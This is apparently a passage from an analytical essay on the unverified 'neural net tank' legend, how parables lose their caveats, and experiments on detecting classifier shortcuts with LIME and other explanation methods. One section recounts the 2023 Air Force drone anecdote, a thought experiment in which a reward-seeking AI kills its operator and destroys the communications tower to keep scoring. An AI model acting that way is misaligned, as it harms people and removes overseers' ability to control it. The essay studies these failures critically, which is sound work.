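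In Blay Whitby's version, from a beginner's guide to AI (2012), a photographer takes pictures of tanks on a range in the morning and of the empty range after lunch. The network learns the angle of the shadows. The older researchers become suspicious when it reports a tank completely hidden behind a sand dune.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told two stories about perceptrons in a video from 2011. In the first, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner of each page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked and found that the perceptron had been using the notes in the corner.

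Minsky's second story is about tanks in a forest. The perceptron separated the two sets of photographs perfectly, but a few hours later the researchers discovered that someone had developed the two rolls of film differently, which made one set slightly darker. The perceptron was measuring the total light. As Branwen observes, Minsky was present for the discovery about the chorales, but he names no person, laboratory or date for the tanks.

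| Version | When | Who | Photographs | What the network detected | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early days of the perceptron | The army | "A number" | Shadows (tanks in sun) | More pictures of the same woods |
| Pereira, 1994 | Not given | US defense contractor | Not given | Average brightness | New images from the client |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | The Pentagon | 200 | Color of the sky (tanks under cloud) | New photographs from the Pentagon |
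| Rice lecture, 2002 | Gulf War | US military | "Multiple" | Blue skies and sharp pictures | Test with real tanks |
| Rugg, 2007 | Not given | NATO researchers | Not given | Sunny or gloomy weather | Live demonstration |
| Minsky, 2011 | Not given | Unnamed US institution | Two rolls of film | Darkness from film processing | Researchers noticed within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | Not given | A research team | Two sets | Angle of shadows | Network reported a hidden tank |

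People clearly invented details when retelling the story. But people add details to true stories too, so the inventions are weak evidence that nothing happened. They are better evidence that nobody telling the story had a written account to check it against.

The differences between versions also affect the story's lesson. Photographing the tanks and the empty woods on the same day would have prevented the error in Fraser's version but not in Minsky's. In Whitby's version, the photographer took both sets on the same day and the network still failed.

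The weather in the story may show who copied whom. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes printed versions from before 1998, and those that mention the weather put the tanks in sunshine. Fraser put them under cloud, as did Null and Lobur. Yudkowsky did too, and he gives the same numbers of photographs as Fraser. The version best known to AI risk writers therefore probably descends from Fraser's page, although some of those writers credit the Dreyfus brothers.

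### Two traces from the 1960s

On February 26, 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story "comes from me". He wrote that about half a century earlier he had been at a meeting in Los Angeles where someone presented a paper on training "a random net" to detect tanks in a picture. At the end, Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

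Fredkin's account is the closest thing to first-hand testimony found so far. He had good reason to be at such a meeting, since in the early 1960s he founded a Los Angeles company that did imaging work, much of it for military uses. But he remembered suggesting an explanation, and did not write that anyone had tested it.

In Fredkin's version, the tanks are in sunshine, as they are in the oldest printed versions. This fits his claim to be the source but isn't strong evidence for it, because an unrelated story would match on this detail by chance about half the time, and after fifty years he may have picked up the detail from retellings.

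The other trace is the 1964 paper that Kaufman's commenter found, "Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis", by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall of the electronics company Philco-Ford. They built a classifier to spot tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal described the work in 1991, in a foreword to a book on neural networks and statistics. The classifier consisted of threshold logic units, each of which switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a set level. Each unit in the first layer received input from a small, overlapping patch of the photograph. Their outputs went to two further levels of weighted units, which made the decision. Kanal and Randall calculated the weights statistically instead of adjusting them step by step through training.

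Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough that the Army agency paying for the project, which had been unclassified until then, classified the final reports. The team could not publish those results, and the funding it had been promised then went to a different group, which was working on optical filtering.

Kanal and Randall also processed the photographs in a way that makes the weather explanation less likely. They used a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point in an image with its neighbors. In the simplest form, a point of brightness b with neighbors b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄ gets the value

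b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ − 4b.

If the whole picture brightens by c, the sum of the four neighbors and 4b both rise by 4c, so the value stays the same. A uniformly bright picture and a uniformly dim one both become all zeros. Only local differences, such as the edges of objects, remain. Kanal and several colleagues had already noted in a 1962 study that the operation removes absolute brightness. Kanal and Randall also reduced the images to two tones, and Branwen doubts that their classifier could have learned overall brightness even by accident.

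That is a good argument against Fredkin's explanation, if Kanal's project was the one he heard about. It is weaker against the Dreyfus brothers' version, in which the network detected shadows, because shadows in sunshine have sharp edges, which a Laplacian preserves. Branwen's other argument also covers shadows, since the photographs in the 1964 paper seem to have been taken in similar, possibly controlled, lighting.

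Agrawala (1977), in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, reprints a 1968 paper by Harley, Kanal and Randall that describes what the team was trying to build. The machine would screen aerial photographs so that human interpreters saw only the ones likely to contain military targets. A typical photograph covered 1,000 by 1,000 feet at a resolution of one foot. At each of the million positions, the machine had to look for 100 kinds of target in 60 orientations, which comes to 6 billion decisions per photograph. The team wanted at most one false alarm per hundred photographs, or one in 600 billion decisions. It also wanted the machine to find 95% of the targets that were "unobscured" and "uncamouflaged".

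These researchers were looking for tanks in plain view in aerial photographs, whereas the story is usually about tanks hidden among trees. A screening machine would also quickly expose a classifier that relied only on the weather, because everything in one photograph is under the same sky and the classifier would report tanks nearly everywhere or nowhere. The 1968 paper sets out a design and does not retest the 1964 classifier, but the researchers gave careful thought to false alarms. They remarked that many pattern recognition papers treated 80 or 90% accuracy as very good, which was nowhere near enough for their purpose.

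### From a question to an anecdote

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* combines the two traces into a history. In the early 1960s, Kanal or Randall gives a talk about the tank classifier, and Fredkin asks whether it has only learned brightness, which nobody in the room can answer. Someone in the audience repeats the question, and after a few retellings the possible flaw has become an actual one. Kanal and Randall never correct the rumor, because the Army has classified their results and they have moved on to other work. The story doesn't explain how the researchers found their mistake, so each teller adds an explanation. Eventually a version reaches Hubert Dreyfus, who publishes it and makes it famous.

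Much of this history is guesswork, though each step is plausible and a good question could easily have been retold as fact. The documents establish that Kanal and Randall worked on recognizing tanks, that Kanal later said the Army had classified the reports, that Fredkin later said he had asked about brightness, and that the Dreyfus brothers published the story in 1992. Nothing in them connects any of these events to the others. If the history needs five such links and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

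The least certain connection is between the talk Fredkin remembered and Kanal's project. Fredkin did not name the speaker, and he remembered a trained "random net", while Kanal and Randall's network was neither random nor, in the usual sense, trained. Fredkin may have forgotten the details. But this account of the story's origin doesn't really depend on Kanal, because Fredkin's question could have grown into the same anecdote whoever gave the talk.

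There were other candidates for the talk. Branwen argues that if another Army program had been the origin, it would probably have left reports that the government has since declassified, and that searches turned up little about tanks. But at least one declassified report describes another learning program for finding tanks. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), which the CIA released in 2005 with the contractor's name removed, covers experiments on aerial photographs supplied by the Army and the Air Force. The researchers had planned to use a learning machine called CONFLEX I, but its disc memory failed, so they simulated it on ordinary computers. The simulation adjusted its weights whenever it made a mistake and stopped when it classified every training picture correctly. This procedure is much closer to Fredkin's description than Kanal and Randall's method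 was.

In one experiment, the program had to distinguish tanks from background. On pictures it had not seen in training, it got 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds right, or 84.3% overall. These figures imply that about five in six test pictures showed tanks, so a program that always answered "tank" would have scored about 83%. The average of the two accuracies, 75%, better indicates how much the program had learned.

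The researchers suspected that "over-training" caused the program's errors, because they had kept training it until it made no mistakes even on very poor examples. They did not blame the weather. Some tellers of the tank story confuse memorization, the fault the researchers suspected, with learning the weather. The researchers also said that grading the photographs for quality was far beyond the scope of their work, so their results can't show whether the tank pictures differed from the others in some irrelevant way.

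Other evidence suggests that the field was busier than Branwen's history implies. A bibliography in Agrawala lists a 1962 paper on CONFLEX I by M. R. Uffelman, who also wrote a chapter on target detection for the 1968 book that includes Harley, Kanal and Randall's chapter. Another CIA file, *REPORT ON PERCEPTRON ((Sanitized)AND CONFLEX(Sanitized)) CONCERNING AUTOMATED IMAGE RECOGNITION*, mentions one program with Air Force support and another that the Navy could no longer afford. Kanal's project was therefore not the only one Fredkin could have heard about, though none of this evidence ties the CONFLEX work to his talk.

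One recollection may support the link to Kanal. In October 2017 Tom White said that Minsky had told a version of the story in classes at MIT about twenty years earlier, and that in this version the results were classified. Kanal had written that the Army classified his results. But secrecy could easily have been added to a story about the military, and White was writing in the same month that Kaufman publicized the 1964 paper, so the publicity may have influenced his memory.

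Secrecy also makes the later silence harder to interpret. Branwen argues that Fredkin knew everybody in a small field, so he would have heard if anyone had proved him right, and would have mentioned it in his email. That is reasonable, but if classification explains why Kanal and Randall never published a rebuttal, it could equally have hidden a confirmation. Kanal's description of the project as a success is better evidence, although he had an interest in remembering it that way.

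Branwen also argues that when a popular story about AI distorts something real, the citations usually lead to a recognizable original. For example, according to another well-known story, the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop thought one graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer. The actual proposal was for ten people to work for two months, and it promised only a significant advance on one or more problems. The tank story has no such document behind it, which should make us doubt it. But the Dartmouth proposal was always public, whereas an embarrassing test on a military project might have left only an internal memo.

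Some of the people Branwen quotes remember different failures that could be real. The reader who heard the tank story in 1990 also recalled reading about a program, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, that was supposed to distinguish Russian, European and American tanks. It had learned to detect trees instead, because the Russian tanks were in forests and the American ones were on open ground. The reader could not remember whether this came from a journal article or a textbook.

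The Army's final reports on the Philco-Ford project would be the most useful documents to find. If they describe tests on photographs from other flights, in other weather, they could show whether Kanal and Randall's classifier really recognized tanks. Identifying the talk that Fredkin attended would require a program or proceedings from the Los Angeles meeting.

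## What an unverified story can and cannot support

The tank story will remain unverified unless the Army's final reports turn up. How much this matters depends on how the story is used. Whether an example is real matters much less when it is used to explain a mechanism than when it is used to show that something is possible, how often it happens or how badly it ends.

### Four jobs for an example

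An invented example can explain a mechanism as well as a real one, and sometimes better, because its author can leave out irrelevant details. The tank story explains distribution shift very well. Someone who has never heard the term can follow how the network passed one test and failed another, and can work out why more photographs from the same outings would not have helped.

Showing that something is possible takes either a proof or a real case. The four rules that fit the tank photographs prove that a program can get a perfect score on held-out photographs while following the wrong rule. This proof holds even if nobody ever photographed a tank. But only a real case can show that a real training procedure, given real photographs, will learn the rule about clouds. Geirhos and colleagues provided a small real case with their stars and moons.

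To estimate how often networks fail in this way, we would need to know how many networks people trained and how many of them failed. Even a fully documented tank failure would be one failure out of an unknown total, so the rate could be one project in ten or one in ten thousand. Collecting more anecdotes doesn't solve this, because people retell striking failures and rarely mention detectors that worked.

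It is hard to get a rate of failure from a list of cases. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) list sixteen AI failures since 1959, including a champion-level Go program losing a game, and describe the trend as exponential. (The second author appears to be Microsoft Word's spellchecker.) Ten of the failures are from 2015 and 2016. But they list only the first occurrence of each kind of failure and don't count the systems in use, so the list could have grown this way even if AI systems were becoming more reliable. They also concede that with looser criteria it could grow almost infinitely.

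The story is weakest as evidence of how badly such failures end. In most versions the army loses some money and is embarrassed. In the Rice lecture, unmanned tanks fire wildly on hazy days. Anyone retelling the story can freely change the ending, so the ending is not evidence of real consequences. Writers on existential risk needed an ending in which nobody can hand the system back, and they had to base it on arguments about powerful optimizers.

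### The defense of parables

Fraser thought it didn't matter whether the story was true, because it illustrated a real problem. David Gerhard took the same view in a 2003 technical report on detecting musical pitch, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes. He considered the story probably apocryphal but thought it described "a true difficulty with neural nets".

Philosophers often argue from invented cases. In one of Bertrand Russell's, a man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, yet most people would deny that he knows the time. The example only has to be possible to refute the idea that a true belief is always knowledge. In the same way, the tank story can refute the idea that a program with a perfect test score must have learned what its makers intended, whether or not the story happened.

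In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky also calls the story a parable "which might or might not be fact". He uses it to argue that success on one source of data doesn't guarantee success on another, and this claim doesn't depend on whether the army ever trained such a network.

*What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019) makes the same point as the tank story with a clearly hypothetical example. In its thought experiment, researchers train a network to recognize fire trucks. A small blue horizontal line appears in every picture of a fire truck and in no other picture. The paper's question is why we should think that the network has learned the correct structure and not a false one.

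The fire truck example leaves its question open, whereas the tank story answers it with a report of what a network did. The comparison with philosophy fails here because a reader can check every step of Russell's example by thinking about it, but cannot check that report the same way. If the report is false, the tank story leaves the question open too.

The defense works for Yudkowsky's statistical point but less well for Fraser's. Fraser used the story to illustrate that networks with more than a few dozen neurons are "virtually impossible to analyze and understand", then discussed investors who would not trust a network to predict the stock market. The claim about analyzing networks is about real ones, so if the events in the story never happened, Fraser needed other evidence for it.

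### Branwen's objections

Branwen decides against continuing to tell the story as a "noble lie", partly because discussions of AI risk already contain too much fiction, such as the inevitable *Terminator* references, and should meet higher standards. Strictly, this objection applies only to people who present the story as fact, since a labeled parable is not a lie. But writers on existential risk ask readers to believe claims about machines that do not exist yet, so their credibility depends heavily on the claims readers can check. Someone who looks up their best-known example and finds no source will reasonably wonder about the others.

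Branwen also objects that the story doesn't show how common or serious the problem is. This is correct, but no single example could, and someone who only wants to explain distribution shift isn't making a claim about frequency. Branwen estimates that the problem is not especially common, since otherwise people could cite many deployed systems that it had made useless. That inference is weak, because companies have little reason to publicize such failures.

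To find out whether a diagnostic tool detects shortcuts, its developers need a real network that uses one, so the tank story is of little use to them. But it has given some developers an idea of what to look for. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Henderson and Rothe quoted Yudkowsky's version in 2017 as a motivation for Picasso, a program that shows which parts of an image influence a network's answer. They also took the idea for a test from the story, and ran Picasso on a real network with a picture of a tank. Covering the tank's treads affected the network's answer, while covering the sky made little difference.

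Branwen's other objections are to the story's moral, which can mislead even when the teller admits that the events are invented. Both faults appear in the popular story that Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, saved Kyoto from the atomic bomb because he had spent his honeymoon there. *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon* (2023) concludes that he did not honeymoon in Kyoto and that the story gives a misleading explanation of what he did during the war.

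Branwen argues that the tank story makes neural networks seem like toys whose failures are obvious and funny, and which anyone can diagnose by comparing some photographs. Branwen is more concerned about failures like adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network that otherwise works perfectly.

This is the best of the objections, and calling the story a parable doesn't answer it. In Fraser's version nobody could explain the failure for a long time, but someone always explains it eventually, because the story needs an explanation to work as an anecdote. People can't tell such a story about a shortcut that no one has noticed. Yudkowsky wanted readers to worry about errors that stay hidden until the system is too powerful to correct, but he illustrated them with one that the customer found almost immediately.

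Branwen's last objection is that the story draws attention to careless data collection when wrong objectives are more dangerous. If the reward is wrong, a better algorithm makes the result worse, and no amount of data will help. Bad data tends to limit itself as a problem, because the mistakes a system makes in use become new training examples.

The tank story can't illustrate a wrong objective, since the army's labels were correct. But mistakes only become useful examples if somebody notices them. A bank that uses a network to reject loan applications, for example, never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. Branwen's contrast between bad data and wrong objectives also leaves out goal misgeneralization, which can happen even when the reward is correct. Replacing the tank story with examples of bad reward functions would make a different point from Yudkowsky's.

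### How the caveat disappears

The defense of parables assumes that readers know when they are reading one. The LessWrong wiki page *Inductive ambiguity* makes this clear by introducing the tank classifier as "one of the old fables in machine learning", but other writers have often told the story without calling it a fable.

Yudkowsky put the warning in a footnote to his 2008 chapter. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker cite the chapter but leave out the warning. They describe a computer vision system that was supposed to classify pictures of tanks but learned to distinguish the backgrounds instead, and call it "a frequently cited example". Their next examples include a simulated cyclist that rode in circles and a program that paused a game to avoid losing, and for these they cite papers by the people who built the systems. Every example has the same kind of bracketed number, so a reader can't tell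 which ones have a first-hand source. In Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020), Yampolskiy used nearly the same sentence about tanks with the same citation, again without the warning.

*The Future of Neural Networks* (2012) gives the story as fact, with a numbered reference. It includes Fraser's unusual opening, in which the Pentagon wants to make its tanks harder to attack, and his remark that a neural network was the only possible way to solve the problem. It leaves out his doubt about the story and changes the weather in the tank photos to sunny.

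Even when a retelling keeps a label such as "parable," readers may still take the story as fact. In October 2017 the *New York Times* reported on a study that claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. The article, which Branwen quotes, credits the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio with "a classic parable" about American and Russian tanks, then describes the Army's program and its 100% accuracy as if they were real. A reader who doesn't take "parable" to mean "invented" would believe that the Army had made this mistake.

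Retellers can easily drop a caveat, but restoring it is hard because they have to check the source. If two out of three retellers keep it, the chance that it is still there after five successive retellings is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%.

The Norwegian anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal described how this happens among scholars in a 2014 article, "Academic urban legends". His main example is the story that people supposedly came to believe spinach was full of iron because a misplaced decimal point made the figure ten times too high. Scholars who repeat this story have cited a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal* by Terence Hamblin, who gave no source for it. One of them did so in an article about how careless citation spreads false data. The criminologist Mike Sutton searched for the misplaced decimal point and found no evidence that it had existed.

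Each writer in a chain of citations may correctly report where they read the claim, but readers see a reference and assume it leads to someone who observed the facts. Several references seem more convincing than one, although they may add no evidence. Suppose one independent witness triples the odds that an event happened. Four independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 3⁴, or 81, but four writers who all relied on the same witness would still only triple them. If the original witness was passing on a good story that would have spread whether or not it was true, the odds would barely change.

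A database can create the same false impression. Incident 29 in the AI Incident Database, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, describes the story as "potentially apocryphal", but the rest of the entry follows the format for real incidents. It names the United States government as the developer, the deployer and the alleged victim. It gives the date as September 20, 2011, and marks this as not an estimate. No known version of the story takes place in 2011, but Thom Blake called it probably apocryphal in a LessWrong comment on September 20 of that year. The editors may have taken the incident's date from his comment.

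None of the three reports attached to the entry is by anyone who saw the network fail. One is a 2016 forum discussion, and the extract displayed in the database is about a different anecdote, in which software allocated food, water and electricity to three astronauts. Another is a copy of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. After an introductory sentence, the copy gives Minsky's account of the tanks without naming him, and it breaks off before Branwen's case that the story is a legend.

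The database published the remaining report itself. The AI Incident Database (2022) listed entries it had downgraded and explained that it had tightened its definition of an incident. For example, it had downgraded an entry about Christmas carols written by a neural network because they were meant to be funny. The editors named Incident 29 as a candidate for downgrading because it "may be apocryphal". As of 2026, the site still lists it as an incident.

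### The drone that attacked its operator

A story about military AI told in London in May 2023 spread much faster than the tank story. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference, and the society published a summary of his talk under a heading about Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. According to the summary, Hamilton described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying the sites, so when the operator told it not to attack, it killed the operator. After its trainers penalized it for that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

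News organizations around the world picked up the story in early June, and the Air Force denied it almost at once. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told *Insider* that there had been no such simulation and that the colonel's remarks were meant to be anecdotal, as the *Guardian* reported in "US air force denies running simulation in which AI drone 'killed' operator" (June 2, 2023). The BBC's "US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test", from the same day, reported that Hamilton had told the Royal Aeronautical Society he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

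The correction doesn't fit very well with the original remarks, in which Hamilton spoke of what "we" had trained the system to do. The Air Force also had an obvious interest in denying the story. But nobody has produced evidence that the simulation took place. Journalists could get a correction within days because they could question a named speaker about something he had said the week before, whereas nobody telling the tank story in 1992 named a person they could contact.

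Hamilton defended the example much as Fraser had defended his. He said the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story is an excellent explanation of specification gaming. The drone earns points for destroying missile sites and loses none for killing its operator, and when the trainers fix that gap, the drone exploits another.

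But the Air Force could have learned something from a real simulation that it could not learn from the thought experiment. For a drone to learn to attack its operator by trial and error, someone would have to program an operator it could attack and make the order to hold fire depend on the operator being alive. The drone would also have to stumble on the attack during training and earn enough extra points from it to repeat it. If researchers had deliberately built such a staged demonstration and published the details, readers could have seen how much of the result came from the learning system and how much from the researchers' setup.

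## A staged demonstration: the husky, the wolf and the snow

The best-known staged demonstration of a shortcut is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the photographs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained this bad classifier for *Why Should I Trust You?*. They wanted to test whether LIME, their method for explaining the outputs of any classifier, would help people notice that a classifier was bad.

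### Training a classifier to fail

The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran each photograph through Inception, an image-recognition neural network that Google had already trained, and took the numbers produced by one of its early layers. They then trained a logistic regression, rather than a neural network, on those numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into the probability that the photograph shows a wolf.

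This training set is the same as the army's, with "wolf" in place of "tank" and "snow" in place of "cloudy", and the same four rules fit it. The choice of an early layer probably favored snow, because early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges and patches of color. These are enough to detect a large white area but don't help much with recognizing the shape of a wolf's face.

The researchers then tried the classifier on 60 more photographs. It output "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's color, position or pose. So "snow" is too specific a description of what it had learned, and it might also have output "wolf" for an animal on pale sand. Ribeiro and colleagues write that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people could detect the problem.

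### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains one output at a time, and it needs no access to the inside of the classifier. For a photograph, it works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighboring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches grayed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives.
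4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the probability from which patches are visible.
6. Show the patches that the linear model counts most heavily in favor of the answer.

In symbols, the explanation of a photograph x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ].

Here f is the classifier, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues use

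L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Each z is a copy of the image with some patches grayed out, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. Ω is zero if g uses at most K patches and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K patches.

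Suppose a photograph of a husky in snow has only two patches, the snow and the dog. Let D² be the number of hidden patches, and choose σ so that each hidden patch halves the weight. With invented probabilities, the four possible copies might look like this:

| Visible patches | Classifier's probability of "wolf" | Weight | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and dog | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 |
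| Snow only | 0.85 | 1/2 | 0.87 |
| Dog only | 0.15 | 1/2 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.14 | 1/4 | 0.10 |

The linear model with the smallest weighted error is

g = 0.10 + 0.77 × snow + 0.07 × dog,

where "snow" and "dog" are 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The snow counts eleven times as much as the dog, so LIME would highlight the snow. The model fits worst when both patches are hidden, because that copy has the least weight.

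Real photographs have too many patches to try every combination. *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (Van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis that repeated the husky experiment on a small scale, divided one picture of a wolf into 72 patches. That gives 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible copies, and the thesis sampled 5,000 of them.

The weights in an explanation are also predictions that we can check. An introductory post, *LIME*, gives the example of a text classifier that assigned one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gave the words "Host" and "NNTP", both from the message's header, weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Without those words, the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and it was. (Nobody had planted this shortcut, which came with a standard collection of newsgroup messages.)

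Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that highlighting patches of an image can't explain some behavior. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", since the tone isn't in any particular place. LIME would have the same problem with several versions of the tank story. If a network measured the average brightness of the whole photograph, every patch would contribute a little, and someone looking at the highlighted patches would probably not guess why they mattered. LIME can much more easily explain a classifier that relies on snow at the bottom of a picture.

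The explanations also depend on how the user sets up the method. Van Busschbach trained a logistic regression on 20 photographs with the same built-in bias, and LIME highlighted snowy patches for a wolf and for a husky in snow. But the results were unstable and depended heavily on how the copies were sampled. The classifier in the thesis also got only seven of ten test photographs right, whereas a classifier that relied only on snow would have got all ten, because snow separated the animals in those too.

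### What 27 people noticed

The subjects in the original experiment were 27 graduate students and professors who worked on machine learning or its applications. Ribeiro and colleagues first showed them ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The researchers asked the subjects whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the subjects LIME's explanations and asked again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each person had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

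Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow, so at least 13 people mentioned snow only after seeing the explanations. At least one of the three who still trusted the classifier had mentioned snow, since only two people didn't.

This is good evidence that a classifier can rely on the background and ignore the animal, and fairly good evidence that explanations can help experts notice this. But every subject saw the explanations, so there is no comparison group, and some might have thought of snow only because the researchers asked them the same questions twice. The ten photographs also contained a strong hint, because the classifier's two mistakes were on the only two in which snow and animal did not go together as they had in training. Almost half the subjects worked out that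 the classifier was relying on snow from the photographs alone.

Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a larger version with better controls in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). They trained a biased classifier on similar photographs and recruited 242 people online. Each person saw examples of the classifier's answers, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and then predicted its answers on new photographs without any explanation. Another group saw highlights that had nothing to do with the classifier, to check whether colorful pictures made people pay more attention.

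After three rounds, people without explanations correctly predicted 62.9% of the classifier's answers, compared with 61.4% for people with the irrelevant highlights and 84.1% for people with Grad-CAM, the best method. Three of the six methods tested were clearly better than no explanation. LIME was not one of the six, but the result supports the general finding of the 2016 experiment and rules out the idea that just any highlighting would have helped.

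The same methods were no help when Colin and colleagues used a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. They suspect this is because the highlights show people where to look but not what to look for. If a network relies on the shape of the ears, the highlights will cover the ears of both foxes. The husky task doesn't have this problem, since anyone can see that a highlighted patch of snow isn't part of a dog.

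Neither experiment measures how often classifiers learn shortcuts by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues chose photographs that made snow a perfect predictor of wolves, so the failure reflects their selection rather than how often wolves happen to be photographed in snow.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer who checks a classifier before releasing it usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three broad types of explanation method in this situation, though not LIME itself. Feature attribution scores each pixel by how much it matters to an output. Concept activation measures how much the output depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced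 an output.

Researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur in the background. In one case, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. To check that the trained network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had put in other age groups. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of those X-rays switched to "pre-puberty", and as sound if none of the planted shortcuts caused 10% or more to switch. This check was stricter than any in the husky experiment.

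When the researchers knew about the tag and gave the network X-rays that contained it, feature attribution highlighted the tag. But it also tended to highlight the tag when the network ignored it, so an engineer could easily raise a false alarm. The blur was hard to detect with feature attribution or concept activation, even for someone looking for it.

To imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the tag, Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays without tags to compare explanations of faulty and sound networks. They concluded that the explanation methods did not reveal the fault, but their numbers for feature attribution are less clear. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 between the two kinds of network, which is only weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the explanations did differ. But an engineer with one network has no sound copy to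 compare it with, and an explanation can't highlight the tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one.

Their study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, is more persuasive. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts but not others.

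| Median rating of the faulty classifier | No warning | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 |

Explanations lowered people's ratings of the faulty classifier, but only to the middle of the scale when there was no warning. People clearly rejected it only when they had both a warning and concept activation. People shown training point ranking also gave a sound classifier a 3, so that rating may reflect general doubt more than discovery of the fault.

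In the husky experiment, 25 of 27 people found the shortcut without an explicit warning. But they were experts, the shortcut was a large white area, and 12 of them had already spotted it from two revealing mistakes. This made them more like the people Adebayo and colleagues warned. The result is evidence that explanations can help people confirm a suspicion, but only weak evidence that explanations can lead people to suspect a shortcut in the first place.

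*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method on unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some may be effective after all. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the study of 200 people, since an explanation can contain useful information that people fail to use.

More recent work tries to rely less on people spotting shortcuts in individual images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) points out that most analyses examine images one at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. Yet networks can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using features that people can't see. The paper proposes an automated audit that looks for image regions linked to a sensitive attribute such as sex. The auditor still has to choose the attribute, so the method helps more with shortcuts people can't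 see than with ones they don't suspect.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a model's output back to specific regions of training images. They report that this exposes shortcuts that conventional attribution misses. For the husky classifier, such a method might trace the misclassification of a husky to its source, the snow in the training photographs of wolves.

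Two papers from 2026 look for patterns across many outputs. The method in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* collects sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations and has people review them. It revealed, for example, that a model was using laughter to detect applause. Nobody has to name laughter as a possible shortcut in advance, but the reviewers have to recognize that the model shouldn't rely on it.

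*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much the image and the text each contribute to a classifier's answer, and flags answers where the balance is unusual. A marker planted in the images raised their average share from 39.6% to 74.9%. At one threshold, the method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, but also flagged 4.4% of the clean inputs in one dataset and 6.7% in the other. The test was small, with at most 15 inputs per group. The method also needs a set of normal inputs for comparison, and if those contained the same shortcut, its effect would look normal.

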